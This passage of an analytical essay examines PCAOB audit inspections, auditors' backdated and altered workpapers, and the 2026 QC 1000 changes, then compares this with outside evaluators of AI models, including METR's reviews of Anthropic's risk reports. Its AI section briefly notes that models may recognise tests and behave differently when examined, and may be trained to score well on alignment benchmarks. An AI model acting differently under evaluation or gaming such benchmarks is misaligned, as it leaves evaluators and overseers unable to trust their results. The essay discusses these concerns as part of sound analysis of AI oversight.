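The inspectors still found problems and referred the audit to the PCAOB's enforcement staff. Senior leaders of the firm then joined the cover-up, and several partners lied under oath. *Protecting Investors through Enforcement* (2016), a speech by the PCAOB's director of enforcement, Claudius Modesti, describes how the cover-up failed. Investigators found different versions of the same workpapers and oddities in their metadata, which records when someone created or changed a document. They also obtained a phone recording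 in which the senior partner most responsible for regulatory compliance told a senior manager to get evidence off his machine and said that everything they had discussed "never happened".

Deloitte Brazil paid $8 million, then the PCAOB's largest penalty, and had to stop accepting certain new audit work until an independent monitor confirmed its progress. The PCAOB also sanctioned 12 individuals and barred or suspended 11 of them. It did not bar or suspend the twelfth, a senior manager who had also altered documents, because he told its staff that the firm's management was obstructing the investigation. The PCAOB (2017) later sanctioned the firm's former chairman and former chief executive over the investigation.

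This case supports inspection more than it supports the complaint about paperwork. Fear of the inspectors led to the forgery, but the audit was already bad, and the bad work might never have come to light without an inspection.

In the same week, the PCAOB announced a case at Deloitte's Mexican firm. Three auditors there deleted and altered archived papers from a 2010 audit of a mining company before the firm's internal review. The two partners among them later gave the altered papers to PCAOB inspectors. The firm paid $750,000 for its poor control over audit files, which teams repeatedly archived late between 2011 and 2015.

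### Changed clocks at Deloitte Canada

The third case arose from an attempt to prevent this kind of misconduct. In October 2016, after the PCAOB had found altered files at a firm outside Canada, Deloitte's global organisation ordered every member firm to hold a call with its audit partners about integrity. It also changed the audit software, which had let auditors choose the date beside their sign-off. From November 7 the software took the date from the computer's clock, and some Canadian auditors responded by changing the clock to backdate their sign-offs.

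The *Settlement Agreement* between CPA Ontario, the province's accounting body, and the firm lists 930 backdated sign-offs by at least 35 people in 39 audits. More than half were made after the audit report was issued but were dated before it. The dates matter because auditors are supposed to complete their reviews before they give an opinion.

Head-office staff had foreseen that auditors might backdate files by changing their computer clocks before anyone reported it. They looked for a technical way to detect or prevent this and found none, then decided not to tell auditors that it was forbidden, in case the warning spread the idea. In early 2017, two partners learned of the practice and told their own teams to stop, but didn't tell the firm's leaders. Other partners were doing it too. The practice came out in February 2018, when another partner complained to senior staff, and the firm blocked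 changes to computer clocks the next month. At least one partner managed to continue until May.

Deloitte hired outside lawyers, who reviewed about 83,000 emails and held about 100 interviews. The firm concluded that its auditors had been trying to record when they really did the work, and so "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way". They could easily have done this correctly by signing with the current date and adding a note saying when they finished the work. The auditors said they wanted to avoid the inconvenience of writing the note, and that guidance had been unclear.

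CPA Ontario's investigators weren't convinced. They found that in many cases the auditor hadn't completed the work on the chosen date. Some computer logs showed that clocks stayed set back for as long as two hours, which is enough time to do audit work and not just enter a sign-off. The logs went back six months at most, and for 731 of the 930 sign-offs Deloitte's reviewers never rated the working paper's importance to the audit. Many of the auditors may well have been tidying the records of work they had actually done, but nobody can now establish how many.

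According to the PCAOB's order, as quoted in Compliance Week, the backdating happened "while teams were assembling a complete and final set of work papers" or earlier, so it wasn't a response to a particular inspection. It resembles everyday defensive documentation more than the Brazilian case does, since auditors falsified dates just to make a file look orderly. Laziness would explain some of the backdating equally well.

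In September 2021, the PCAOB fined Deloitte $350,000 and the Canadian audit regulator charged it C$100,000 in costs. CPA Ontario later added a C$900,000 fine and C$695,000 in costs. The firm disciplined 12 partners and 12 employees.

### Why nobody knows how common this is

Other auditors have since altered audit files too. At the New York firm Raines & Fischer, staff created and changed workpapers before inspections in 2020 and 2022. To hide the changes, they reset computer clocks and printed documents to PDF, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Punishes New York Audit Firm, Three Partners for Deceiving Inspection Staff*. A partner at another firm, SKP, led a months-long effort to alter and backdate files before a 2021 inspection. Compliance Chief 360's *PCAOB Hits Audit Partner with Record $150,000 Penalty* reports that the partner denied this even after inspectors pointed to the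 modification dates in the software. In February 2025, the PCAOB (2025) permanently barred Heber Maughan, who had given altered papers to inspectors twice and then to the investigators looking into those inspections.

These cases show that some auditors, at large and small firms and in several countries, wanted a clean file badly enough to risk their careers, but they don't show how common this was. The PCAOB had disciplined 150 firms and 153 individuals by December 2016, according to Modesti. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 17 actions in 2020, 51 in 2024 and 37 in 2025. Those totals cover every kind of misconduct, and they depend on how hard the PCAOB looks. In 2016 it made altered files a higher priority for its enforcement staff, according to its *Enforcement Spotlight* page. Cases also stay secret until they are settled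 or the auditor has had a chance to appeal, so the published figures lag behind the misconduct.

The larger problem is that the true number depends on the share of cases that the PCAOB detects, which nobody knows:

true cases = detected cases / share detected

Suppose inspectors review 800 audits a year, about as many as in 2024, and the PCAOB detects altered files in five of them. If it catches half of all such cases, ten of the inspected audits had altered files, or 1 in 80. If it catches one case in 20, 100 of them did, or 1 in 8.

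Only a small share of altered files may be detected. Inspectors praised two of the KPMG audits whose files Sweet had reviewed, and that scheme and the Canadian one each came to light only because a partner inside the firm spoke up. Modesti told accountants in 2016 that the "overwhelming majority" of auditors follow the rules. This may be true, and it fits the survey in which about half of inspectors called the fixing of closed files rare, but enforcement cases can't confirm it. Checking the metadata of a random sample of files would give a better estimate of how common alteration is, though it would still miss changes made while a file was open, as KPMG's were.

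## What happened when regulators tried to reduce paperwork

If detailed rules and inspections lead auditors to produce needless paperwork, relaxing them should make audits cheaper without lowering their quality. In 2007, the PCAOB replaced its standard on auditing companies' internal controls with a more flexible one. In 2026, it began to redesign its inspections and cut several requirements from a new standard on audit firms' quality control. Researchers have had years to study the 2007 change, but the 2026 changes have barely begun.

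### From Standard 2 to Standard 5

Auditors first gave opinions on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) under Auditing Standard 2, which the PCAOB adopted in 2004. The standard had detailed requirements. Auditors had to follow at least one transaction from start to finish through every major process, rely mainly on their own tests rather than those of the company's staff, and give a separate opinion on management's assessment of the controls. Companies complained about the cost and said that auditors treated the standard as a checklist, spending time on controls whose failure could never lead to a serious error in the financial statements.

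Auditing Standard 5 replaced Auditing Standard 2 for financial years ending on or after November 15, 2007. Auditors now start with the accounts as a whole and work down to the controls whose failure could cause a material error. They can rely more on other people's tests where the risk is low, and they no longer give a separate opinion on management's assessment. In the goodwill example, they could spend less time on who approves travel expenses and more on who checks the 3 percent growth rate.

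Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2010), in *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing*, compared audit fees under the two standards and found that fees under Standard 5 were lower on average and more closely matched clients' risk of fraud. Suppose a safe client and a risky one each paid $1 million under the old standard, and only the safe client's fee drops, to $800,000. The average fee falls by 10 percent, and the auditor's effort probably fits the risk better.

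That is consistent with Standard 2 having forced auditors to do pointless work for safe clients, but fees can't prove it, because some of the abandoned tests may occasionally have found a problem. Schroeder and Shepardson (2016) studied the quality of companies' controls in *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control System Quality?* Their results suggest that controls improved when auditors began to examine them and that some of the improvement faded after Standard 5. However, outsiders can't observe controls directly, and the financial crisis began at about the same time as the new standard.

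Auditors' opinions also suggest that something useful was lost. DeFond and Lennox found that the share of misstating clients that received a warning about weak controls from the Big Four fell from 19.9 to 3.8 percent between 2005 and 2010. Standard 5 was introduced in 2007, but we can't attribute the whole decline to it because auditors may have become less strict before then.

After the PCAOB's crackdown on ICFR audits, the share was back up to 9 percent by 2013. The recovery was therefore

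(9 − 3.8) / (19.9 − 3.8) ≈ 32 percent

of the fall. Inspectors seem to have restored about a third of what auditors had stopped catching.

Inspectors found far more ICFR deficiencies during the crackdown, even though Standard 5 remained in force throughout. Some auditors had taken the new standard as permission to do less, but inspectors disagreed. A regulator that wants less paperwork therefore has to change both its standards and what its inspectors ask for.

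### A plan to inspect the firm first

PCAOB inspectors currently review a sample of audits and use it to draw conclusions about the firm's quality control system, with fairly little direct testing of that system. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, proposed that inspectors concentrate on the system and use audit files to check that it works in practice, because "audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements". CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* dates the speech to June 4, 2026.

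Logothetis supported the argument with old scandals. At Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, some people reportedly knew the right accounting answer, but the firm had no reliable way to make sure that answer was adopted. At Adelphia, a cable company that collapsed in 2002, the auditor's system correctly flagged the client as risky and brought in a special review partner, but this allegedly had no real effect on the audit.

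The Adelphia case also shows the danger of the plan. The audit firm had a sensible procedure and followed it, at least on paper. An inspector who checked only whether risky clients got a special reviewer would have passed the firm.

Logothetis intends to keep reviewing files, but in May described the reviews as "validation, rather than the core emphasis" (*Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*). A few weeks earlier, Logothetis had told the PCAOB's investor advisers that inspectors might even look at more files than before, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair addresses the board's credibility problem*. Inspectors would concentrate on the riskiest area of an audit, such as income tax for a company like Coca-Cola that operates all over the world.

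At the same meeting Ken Goldman, a former finance chief of Yahoo, asked for inspection reports that better distinguish genuine errors from "paperwork issues". Complaints about defensive documentation usually come from auditors, but Goldman was advising on behalf of investors.

On May 28, the PCAOB (2026) announced an Inspections Modernization Council to advise on the redesign and invited investors, company executives, academics, technologists and auditors to apply. The council met in July and August, and the PCAOB (2026) then published some of the discussion materials. PCAOB staff wrote these materials and the Board has not approved them, so they show what the staff is considering rather than what inspectors will do.

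In the staff's illustration, inspectors first assess how risky the firm is. They look at its clients, its leadership and pay, the results of its own quality reviews, and outside signs such as lawsuits and past inspections. They then use the firm's risk to decide how many audits to review in the traditional way.

| | Lower-risk firm | Higher-risk firm |
|---|---|---|
| Random, traditional file reviews at a firm inspected every year | 10 to 25 | 25 to 60 |
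| The same at a firm inspected every three years | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Relying on the firm's own tests of its controls | Yes, with some re-performance | No |

The table understates the total because inspectors would add audits chosen for risk and others to test particular controls. They reviewed 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025.

The staff also proposes to replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C of the inspection report with a severity scale. An "audit failure" would mean that the auditor lacked enough evidence and should do more work, or might not be independent of the client. "Improvement required" would cover significant breaches where the rest of the evidence makes a material error unlikely. The lowest grade would include minor gaps in documentation where the archived file still supports the opinion, and the report wouldn't mention these gaps.

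In the goodwill example, the auditor who initialed "growth rate evaluated" without evaluating it would presumably still have an audit failure. A team that tested the growth rate properly but forgot to record the date of one industry forecast would have nothing to fear. The senior auditor who did good work but wrote none of it down might still get the lowest grade, because that grade depends on what is in the archived file.

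On June 25, the PCAOB also set up a formal process for firms to ask its staff how the standards apply (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*). Its aims include "timely resolution of interpretive questions" (quoted in Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Unveils Firm Consultation Process to Drive Audit Quality Improvement*). An auditor who can ask whether two outside forecasts are enough has less reason to attach six in case an inspector asks later. But a firm might also turn each answer into a form that every team must complete, as Australian firms did with their regulator's requests.

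### What the Board cut from QC 1000

The redesigned inspections would rely on QC 1000, a standard on audit firms' quality control. It replaces rules that the profession wrote and the PCAOB adopted as a stopgap in 2003. Under QC 1000, a firm sets objectives for the quality of its audits, identifies what could prevent it from meeting them, responds to those risks, and monitors whether its responses work.

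For example, a firm might decide that its teams accept clients' forecasts too readily, and require a valuation specialist on every large goodwill audit. It would then have to find out whether the specialists made any difference. According to the PCAOB's *Quality Control*, the firm must evaluate the whole system once a year and report the result within 60 days on a form the public can't see.

The Board adopted QC 1000 in May 2024 over the dissent of one member, Christina Ho. The SEC approved it that September, although Commissioner Hester Peirce (2024) objected that the SEC was rushing and that the standard would burden firms that audit no public companies or brokers. QC 1000 was due to take effect on December 15, 2025, but in August 2025 the Board postponed it by a year. Ho supported the delay and said that a more deliberative Board would probably not have needed one, according to Thomson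 Reuters' *SEC opens comment period on PCAOB’s delay of quality control standard*.

Audit firms used the extra year to ask for changes. Many already follow ISQM 1, an international standard on the same subject, and didn't want to run two systems. The PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026) records their complaint that QC 1000's more prescriptive requirements added cost and complexity "without commensurate audit-quality benefit". Some firms warned that auditors, particularly foreign ones, might give up their PCAOB registration. Investor groups mostly accepted the delay but cautioned the Board against using it to weaken the standard.

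On September 9, 2026, the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments that relaxed or removed several requirements.

| QC 1000 as adopted in 2024 | QC 1000 as amended |
|---|---|
| Every registered firm designs a quality control system, even if it does no audits under PCAOB standards | Only firms with work that the standards cover need a system |
| Firms with more than 100 public clients appoint an outsider to evaluate their judgments about their own system | No outsider is necessary |
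| After finding a deficiency in one audit, the firm considers whether others have the same problem | It does so only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to an unsupported or wrong conclusion |
| The firm evaluates its system as of September 30 | The firm chooses the date |
| The firm keeps its quality control records for seven years | It keeps them for five years, under simpler rules |

The Board also let firms divide some quality control jobs among several people or give them to outsiders. It eased the rules on the performance figures that firms publish about themselves, and brought the wording of firms' annual conclusions closer to that of other standards. A firm can now count its other safeguards when deciding whether a weakness amounts to a deficiency. If its training on forecasts is poor, for instance, the firm might argue that its specialists would have caught the errors.

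Several of these cuts remove paperwork that probably did little good. A firm with no relevant audits has no reason to design an elaborate system for them. Checking hundreds of audits because one page lacked a date would also be a poor use of time.

Cutting the outside evaluator is harder to defend. Only 14 of more than 1,600 firms had enough clients in 2023 for the rule to apply, according to the SEC's *Modernizing Audit Firm Quality Control Standards*. Some of them said they couldn't find qualified people. Jeffrey Mahoney of the Council of Institutional Investors replied on behalf of the PCAOB's investor advisers that some independent challenge was critical. He thought the Board had overestimated the cost by using the pay of directors at large public companies as a benchmark. He also thought it had ignored a benefit of having an outside evaluator at a time when private equity investors were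 buying into audit firms and might put more pressure on them to make money.

Logothetis answered that the firm would choose and pay the evaluator and could remove them, so the evaluator might prefer to keep the firm happy, the reporter Soyoung Ho writes in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. Logothetis is right that this weakens the safeguard. But companies also choose and pay their auditors. Congress kept audits and created the PCAOB to address that conflict of interest.

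The vote was unanimous, although board member George Botic said he was disappointed that the Board had dropped the evaluator requirement entirely. The Board had considered keeping it for the five firms with more than 500 public clients, and Botic doubted that cost was a serious problem for them. He also thought the economic analysis didn't make an obvious case for removing the requirement, just as it hadn't made an incontrovertible case for adopting it in 2024.

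The SEC approved the amendments to QC 1000 on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The standard still takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*).

Regulators usually let a standard operate for a few years before revising it. Logothetis decided not to wait, so that firms wouldn't spend money on requirements that the Board later changed. This was considerate to the firms, but it means nobody will find out whether the outside evaluators would have caught anything.

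### How the changes could free auditors to think

The best argument for inspecting systems is that the causes of a bad audit often lie outside the file. A team that misses a doubtful forecast may have been working on four other clients that week. The staff's list of controls that inspectors would probably always test includes training, workload, and how people are assigned to audits. In an early version of Bhaskar's experiment, the harm from inspection seemed to disappear when players had more effort available. A firm might therefore improve judgment more by fixing its staffing than by adding another memo.

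In Aobdia's comparison of eight large firms, those that fixed more of the quality control problems the PCAOB had criticized did better audits with fewer partner hours.

The severity scale could help as well. The hypothetical partner with one spare hour chose documentation because it cut the chance of a finding by 2 percentage points. Suppose that minor gaps no longer appear in the report, so that the hour cuts the chance of a damaging finding by only 1 point. It is then worth

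0.3 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.30

to the partner, while an hour of judgment is still worth 0.35. The partner now chooses judgment, although inspections are as frequent as before.

Some critics want to go further. In an article for the Cato Institute, a former PCAOB board member proposes that inspectors review fewer of a firm's audits once they have confirmed that its quality control works. The former member argues that inspectors fault auditors for missing procedures or records even when the auditors reached the right conclusion by other means. However, a right conclusion is a poor defence for an auditor who had no good reason to reach it. The former member also cites a rise in deficiency rates while restatements fell as evidence of a "check-the-box" approach. That evidence is now weaker because deficiency rates fell in 2024 and 2025.

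### How the paperwork could move to head office

The plan could instead shift defensive documentation from the audit file to the firm's compliance department. Inspectors would begin with "baseline" documents, including the firm's risk assessment, tables matching risks to controls, a memo explaining its conclusion, and records of how it fixed its deficiencies. A firm can polish all of these without changing any of its audits. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a head office, like a partner, will put more effort into whatever the inspector can easily see.

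The audit file might not get shorter. A head office that has to prove its teams question clients' forecasts will want evidence from those teams, and forms are the easiest evidence to collect. Power's theory predicts roughly this, with simple records from each audit feeding into a summary that makes the whole firm look well run.

The staff's plan also gives firms a reason to be less candid. Inspectors would judge how risky a firm is partly from the firm's evaluation of its own system, so a firm that reports serious weaknesses may face more file reviews than one that reports no problems. Inspectors could compare the evaluation with past findings and lawsuits, but those reveal problems late.

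The risk grows if inspectors rely on the firm's own tests. Among other questions about testing whether controls work, the staff asked the council, "Is independent testing necessary?" In 2012, BDO's own reviewers missed serious deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors then found, which suggests that independent testing is necessary.

Fewer traditional reviews would also make bad audits easier to miss. If 8 percent of a firm's audits are deficient, the chance that a random sample of n audits includes at least one of them is

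1 − 0.92ⁿ

This comes to about 57 percent for 10 audits, 88 percent for 25 and more than 99 percent for 64. The extra audits that inspectors chose for risk would raise the first two figures. But random samples of this size are poor for tracking a firm over time. If 2 audits out of 25 are deficient, the sample's rate is 8 percent, but the firm's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 percent.

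Aobdia found that audit quality declined after clean inspections. If regulators reviewed fewer files overall, partners would notice that they were less likely to be inspected, and quality could decline in many more audits.

Investors might also learn less. Logothetis has promised not to move findings into less visible parts of the reports, but the law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control private unless the firm fails to fix the problems. If inspectors concentrate more on quality control, more of their conclusions will be private. The staff suggests publishing each firm's own conclusion about its system, if the firm has made it public, but that is a poor substitute for the inspectors' view.

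Money is another difficulty. Logothetis said that the new model would require investment in people and technology, but the PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, according to *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026). Inspectors can read a firm's memos about its system fairly quickly, but finding out whether the system changes what auditors do takes much longer. With fewer staff, inspectors may be tempted to review only the memos.

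I think the paperwork is more likely to move than to disappear, unless inspectors focus mainly on how an audit firm's controls affect actual audits. Experience with Standard 5 supports this, because auditors responded to what inspectors looked for. When inspectors looked less closely at clients' controls, auditors reported fewer weak ones.

### Evidence from abroad and when to expect results

Other countries have already moved to this kind of quality control. ISQM 1, the international standard that audit firms wanted the PCAOB to follow more closely, took effect in December 2022. The share of inspected audits with findings in the regulators' combined survey rose slightly in 2025, so the survey offers no evidence that the standard quickly improved audits. The comparison is rough, because regulators choose and judge audits differently and new systems take time to work. ISQM 1 also changed the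 rules for firms, not how regulators inspect them.

Results from the United States will take years. A firm must have operated under QC 1000 for at least five months before its first evaluation, so the earliest evaluations will come in mid-May 2027 and the earliest reports will be due in mid-July. The first audits to cover a full calendar year under the standard will be those for 2027. On the current timetable, inspectors would review them in 2028 and publish the results in 2029.

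Even then, comparing deficiency rates before and after the changes would prove little, because the rates had already dropped sharply in 2025, before any of the changes, and the PCAOB now has a smaller budget and new leadership. If the Board adopts the severity scale, Part I.A will also disappear, along with the deficiency rate that readers have used to track the firms since the reports took their present form. Inspectors could preserve the comparison by continuing to record whether each audit would have received a Part I.A finding under the old rules.

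## Whether inspected AI evaluators would drift toward paperwork

AI evaluators test what an AI model can do and how well its developer controls it, then give an opinion on how dangerous the model is. Their job is starting to look like auditing. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Nobody yet inspects these evaluators as the PCAOB inspects auditors, so the prediction that they would write defensively is based mostly on how auditors responded to inspection.

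### What an evaluator's file would hold

Suppose a developer asks an evaluator to test whether its new model could break into a company's network without human help. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 10 percent of attempts. The evaluator builds 40 practice networks and has the model attack each one five times. The model succeeds in 12 of the 200 attempts, or 6 percent, and the evaluator reports that the result is below the threshold.

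But 30 of the failed attempts ended early because the testing software crashed. If eight of those had succeeded, the model would have had 20 successes, or exactly 10 percent. If the crashes were random, the evaluator should expect only about two more successes, since the model succeeded in 12 of the 170 attempts that ran to the end. But if the software tends to crash during long attacks, when the model is already deep in a network, eight is quite believable. The evaluator's opinion therefore depends on a judgment about why the software crashed, just as the opinion in the goodwill audit depended on the 3 percent growth rate.

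| Part of the file | What it records here | What a reader may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | 40 networks, five attempts each, a 10 percent threshold | Whether real networks are easier to attack |
| Model version | The exact model and settings | Whether the developer released the same ones |
| Access | What the evaluator could see and use | What the developer held back |
| Prompts and tools | The instructions and software the model had | Whether better ones would have led to more successes |
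| Logs | Every command in all 200 attempts | Whether the model was trying its best |
| Scoring | 12 successes, with crashes counted as failures | Whether that rule was sensible |
| Reasoning | Why the evaluator trusts the 6 percent | Whether the reasons came before the conclusion |

Audit files have counterparts to most of these, but a model, unlike a client's accounts, might behave differently when it is examined. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its evidence that the company's models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

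Some evaluations cover companies as well as models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The file for such an evaluation would contain more interviews and company documents, so it would look more like an auditor's.

### Who checks evaluators now

The companies made their promise in an accord they signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism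 and police yourselves." The companies have set dates in January for control standards, so they are due to hire the auditors before settling the standards to audit against.

For now, developers largely decide who is fit to evaluate them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong, and for independence, which rules out holding its shares. These criteria are reasonable, but Anthropic itself applies them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as complementing companies' internal safety processes rather than replacing them.

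ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard that ISO and IEC published jointly in July 2025, is the closest thing to a rule for the checkers themselves (ISO, 2025). It applies to bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Its requirements are meant to support the certifiers' "competence, consistency and reliability" (IEC, 2025). Accreditors or other certifiers can use it as the criteria for assessing a certifier (ISO, 2025).

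One kind of AI auditor, the certifier of management systems, can already expect somebody to check its work. But a management system consists of a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures, so a certifier could correctly find that a developer has a procedure for testing its models without learning whether one of them can break into a network. Certification resembles the PCAOB's plan to inspect the firm first, and it has the same weakness if nobody checks the procedure's results.

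The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" uses such as deciding on loans or welfare benefits. Fortune (2026) calls this assessment external, but the Act lets providers do it themselves for most such uses. The EU has postponed the requirement until at least December 2027. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models, and Fortune reports that some people think the Act and the code together imply a need for independent auditors. Even if they are right, Europe would have more evaluators but still no inspector to review their files.

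American states have also concentrated on developers. New York's RAISE Act sets safety and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI with revenue above $500 million and takes effect in January 2027, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). Congress may override some of these laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted as a variation on the proposed federal Frontier Act, and complains that it would displace much state law.

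In January 2026, Brundage and 47 co-authors published the fullest proposal for AI auditing, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage 2026). It proposes that outsiders with deep access to confidential information verify developers' claims about safety and security and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. The audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. The four proposed "AI Assurance Levels" range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous verification, using methods meant to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors.

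*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first level as a baseline for advanced AI generally. Fortune describes that level as similar to the outside testing that developers already arrange, with limited access. An inspector who demanded full documentation of a first-level audit might get thorough records from an evaluator who had seen little.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Whom it checks |
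|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | Employers that use automated hiring tools |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but postponed | Providers of AI for those uses |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Published; signing is voluntary | Developers |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published; voluntary | Certifiers of AI management systems |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Developers |
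| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Large developers |
| Frontier Act and Anthropic's draft | Proposals | Developers |
| AI Assurance Levels | Proposal | Developers |

### Bias audits in New York City

Local Law 144 is the best available example of a government enforcing an AI audit requirement. Employers in the city may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects different groups. If it selects 20 percent of men and 15 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is

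15 / 20 = 0.75

The law sets no ratio that a tool must reach, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is poor. An official can confirm in a few minutes that the summary exists, is recent and has the right columns, but would need much longer to find out whether the auditor's data resemble the employer's actual applicants.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection apparently struggled even with the quick part. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 called the department's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also mentions incomplete documentation, little proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews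 of the bias audits. The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

The Comptroller's staff in effect re-performed the department's review and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one. Some of the 17 may turn out not to be breaches, but the gap is good evidence that re-performance can expose a careless inspector.

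New York's experience is poor evidence on defensive documentation, because the department inspected so lightly that bias auditors had little reason to fear it, whereas American financial auditors feared the PCAOB. It suggests a more mundane danger, that a government will require a document and then hardly read it. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and its later reviews might show whether bias auditors start writing for the inspector if inspection becomes more thorough.

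### Judging safety from a written account

METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk reports are closer to what a PCAOB inspector does. Anthropic publishes these reports to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has had to decide whether the evidence supports that conclusion, as an inspector does with an auditor's work. However, the reports are a developer's account of its own models rather than an evaluator's files.

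The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend) makes eight numbered claims, many with sub-claims. It also includes a list of limitations and a review of the argument by Anthropic's own model, Claude. It would satisfy anyone who checks files for completeness.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate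 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Length and structure didn't persuade these readers, which counts against the simplest version of the worry about paperwork. Readers of the public version were less able to judge Anthropic's monitoring, because it left out the examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

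In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field, supported it.

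A PCAOB inspector would recognise this as a Part I.A finding on accounts that were probably right. METR then checked the conclusion against its own tests, which the inspector could not have done.

Anthropic planned to revise the February report after METR's comments, and METR sensibly published separate reviews of the original and the expected revision. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. Revision probably improves a safety report, but it also makes the final version a less reliable record of what the developer knew when it first reached its conclusion, which is why auditors may not delete anything from a completed file.

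By November, Anthropic had given a METR team much more access, similar to an employee's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The section METR reviewed covers a different risk from the one Jurkovic and colleagues assessed, so the two reviews can't show how much access changes a verdict.

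METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR's better access did not extend to everyone else. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Any future inspector of METR's work would need to see that evidence too, and would face the same ambiguity.

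### Where the comparison with auditors holds

Evaluators, like auditors, are short of time. Fortune reports that finding enough qualified people is a problem for the January auditing proposal, and METR's reviews have ranged from lightweight to very deep. An evaluator who spends a day formatting the file has one less day to investigate 30 crashed attempts.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether an evaluator's judgments are sound. Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to know whether they just trained their models to score well. Cotra also finds developers' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. In financial auditing, goodwill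 is difficult to value too, but auditors and inspectors at least share a formula for it.

The third similarity, fear of a bad finding, is a guess. No inspector publishes deficiency rates for evaluators, so nobody has seen how evaluators react to them. A public finding could presumably damage an evaluator's reputation and make it lose its next contract, and a developer that wanted to drop a demanding evaluator could use the finding as an excuse.

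### Where it breaks down

An inspector could often repeat an evaluator's test if the developer still makes the same model available. Running another 200 attacks on practice networks might take days and wouldn't disturb anybody. The second result won't match the first exactly. With 12 successes in 200 attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5 to 10.2 percent. The range should be even wider, because five attacks on the same network aren't independent of each other. So a rerun that gives 8 percent doesn't show that the evaluator did anything wrong. The range also just reaches the 10 percent threshold, and a candid evaluator would have mentioned that even without the crashes.

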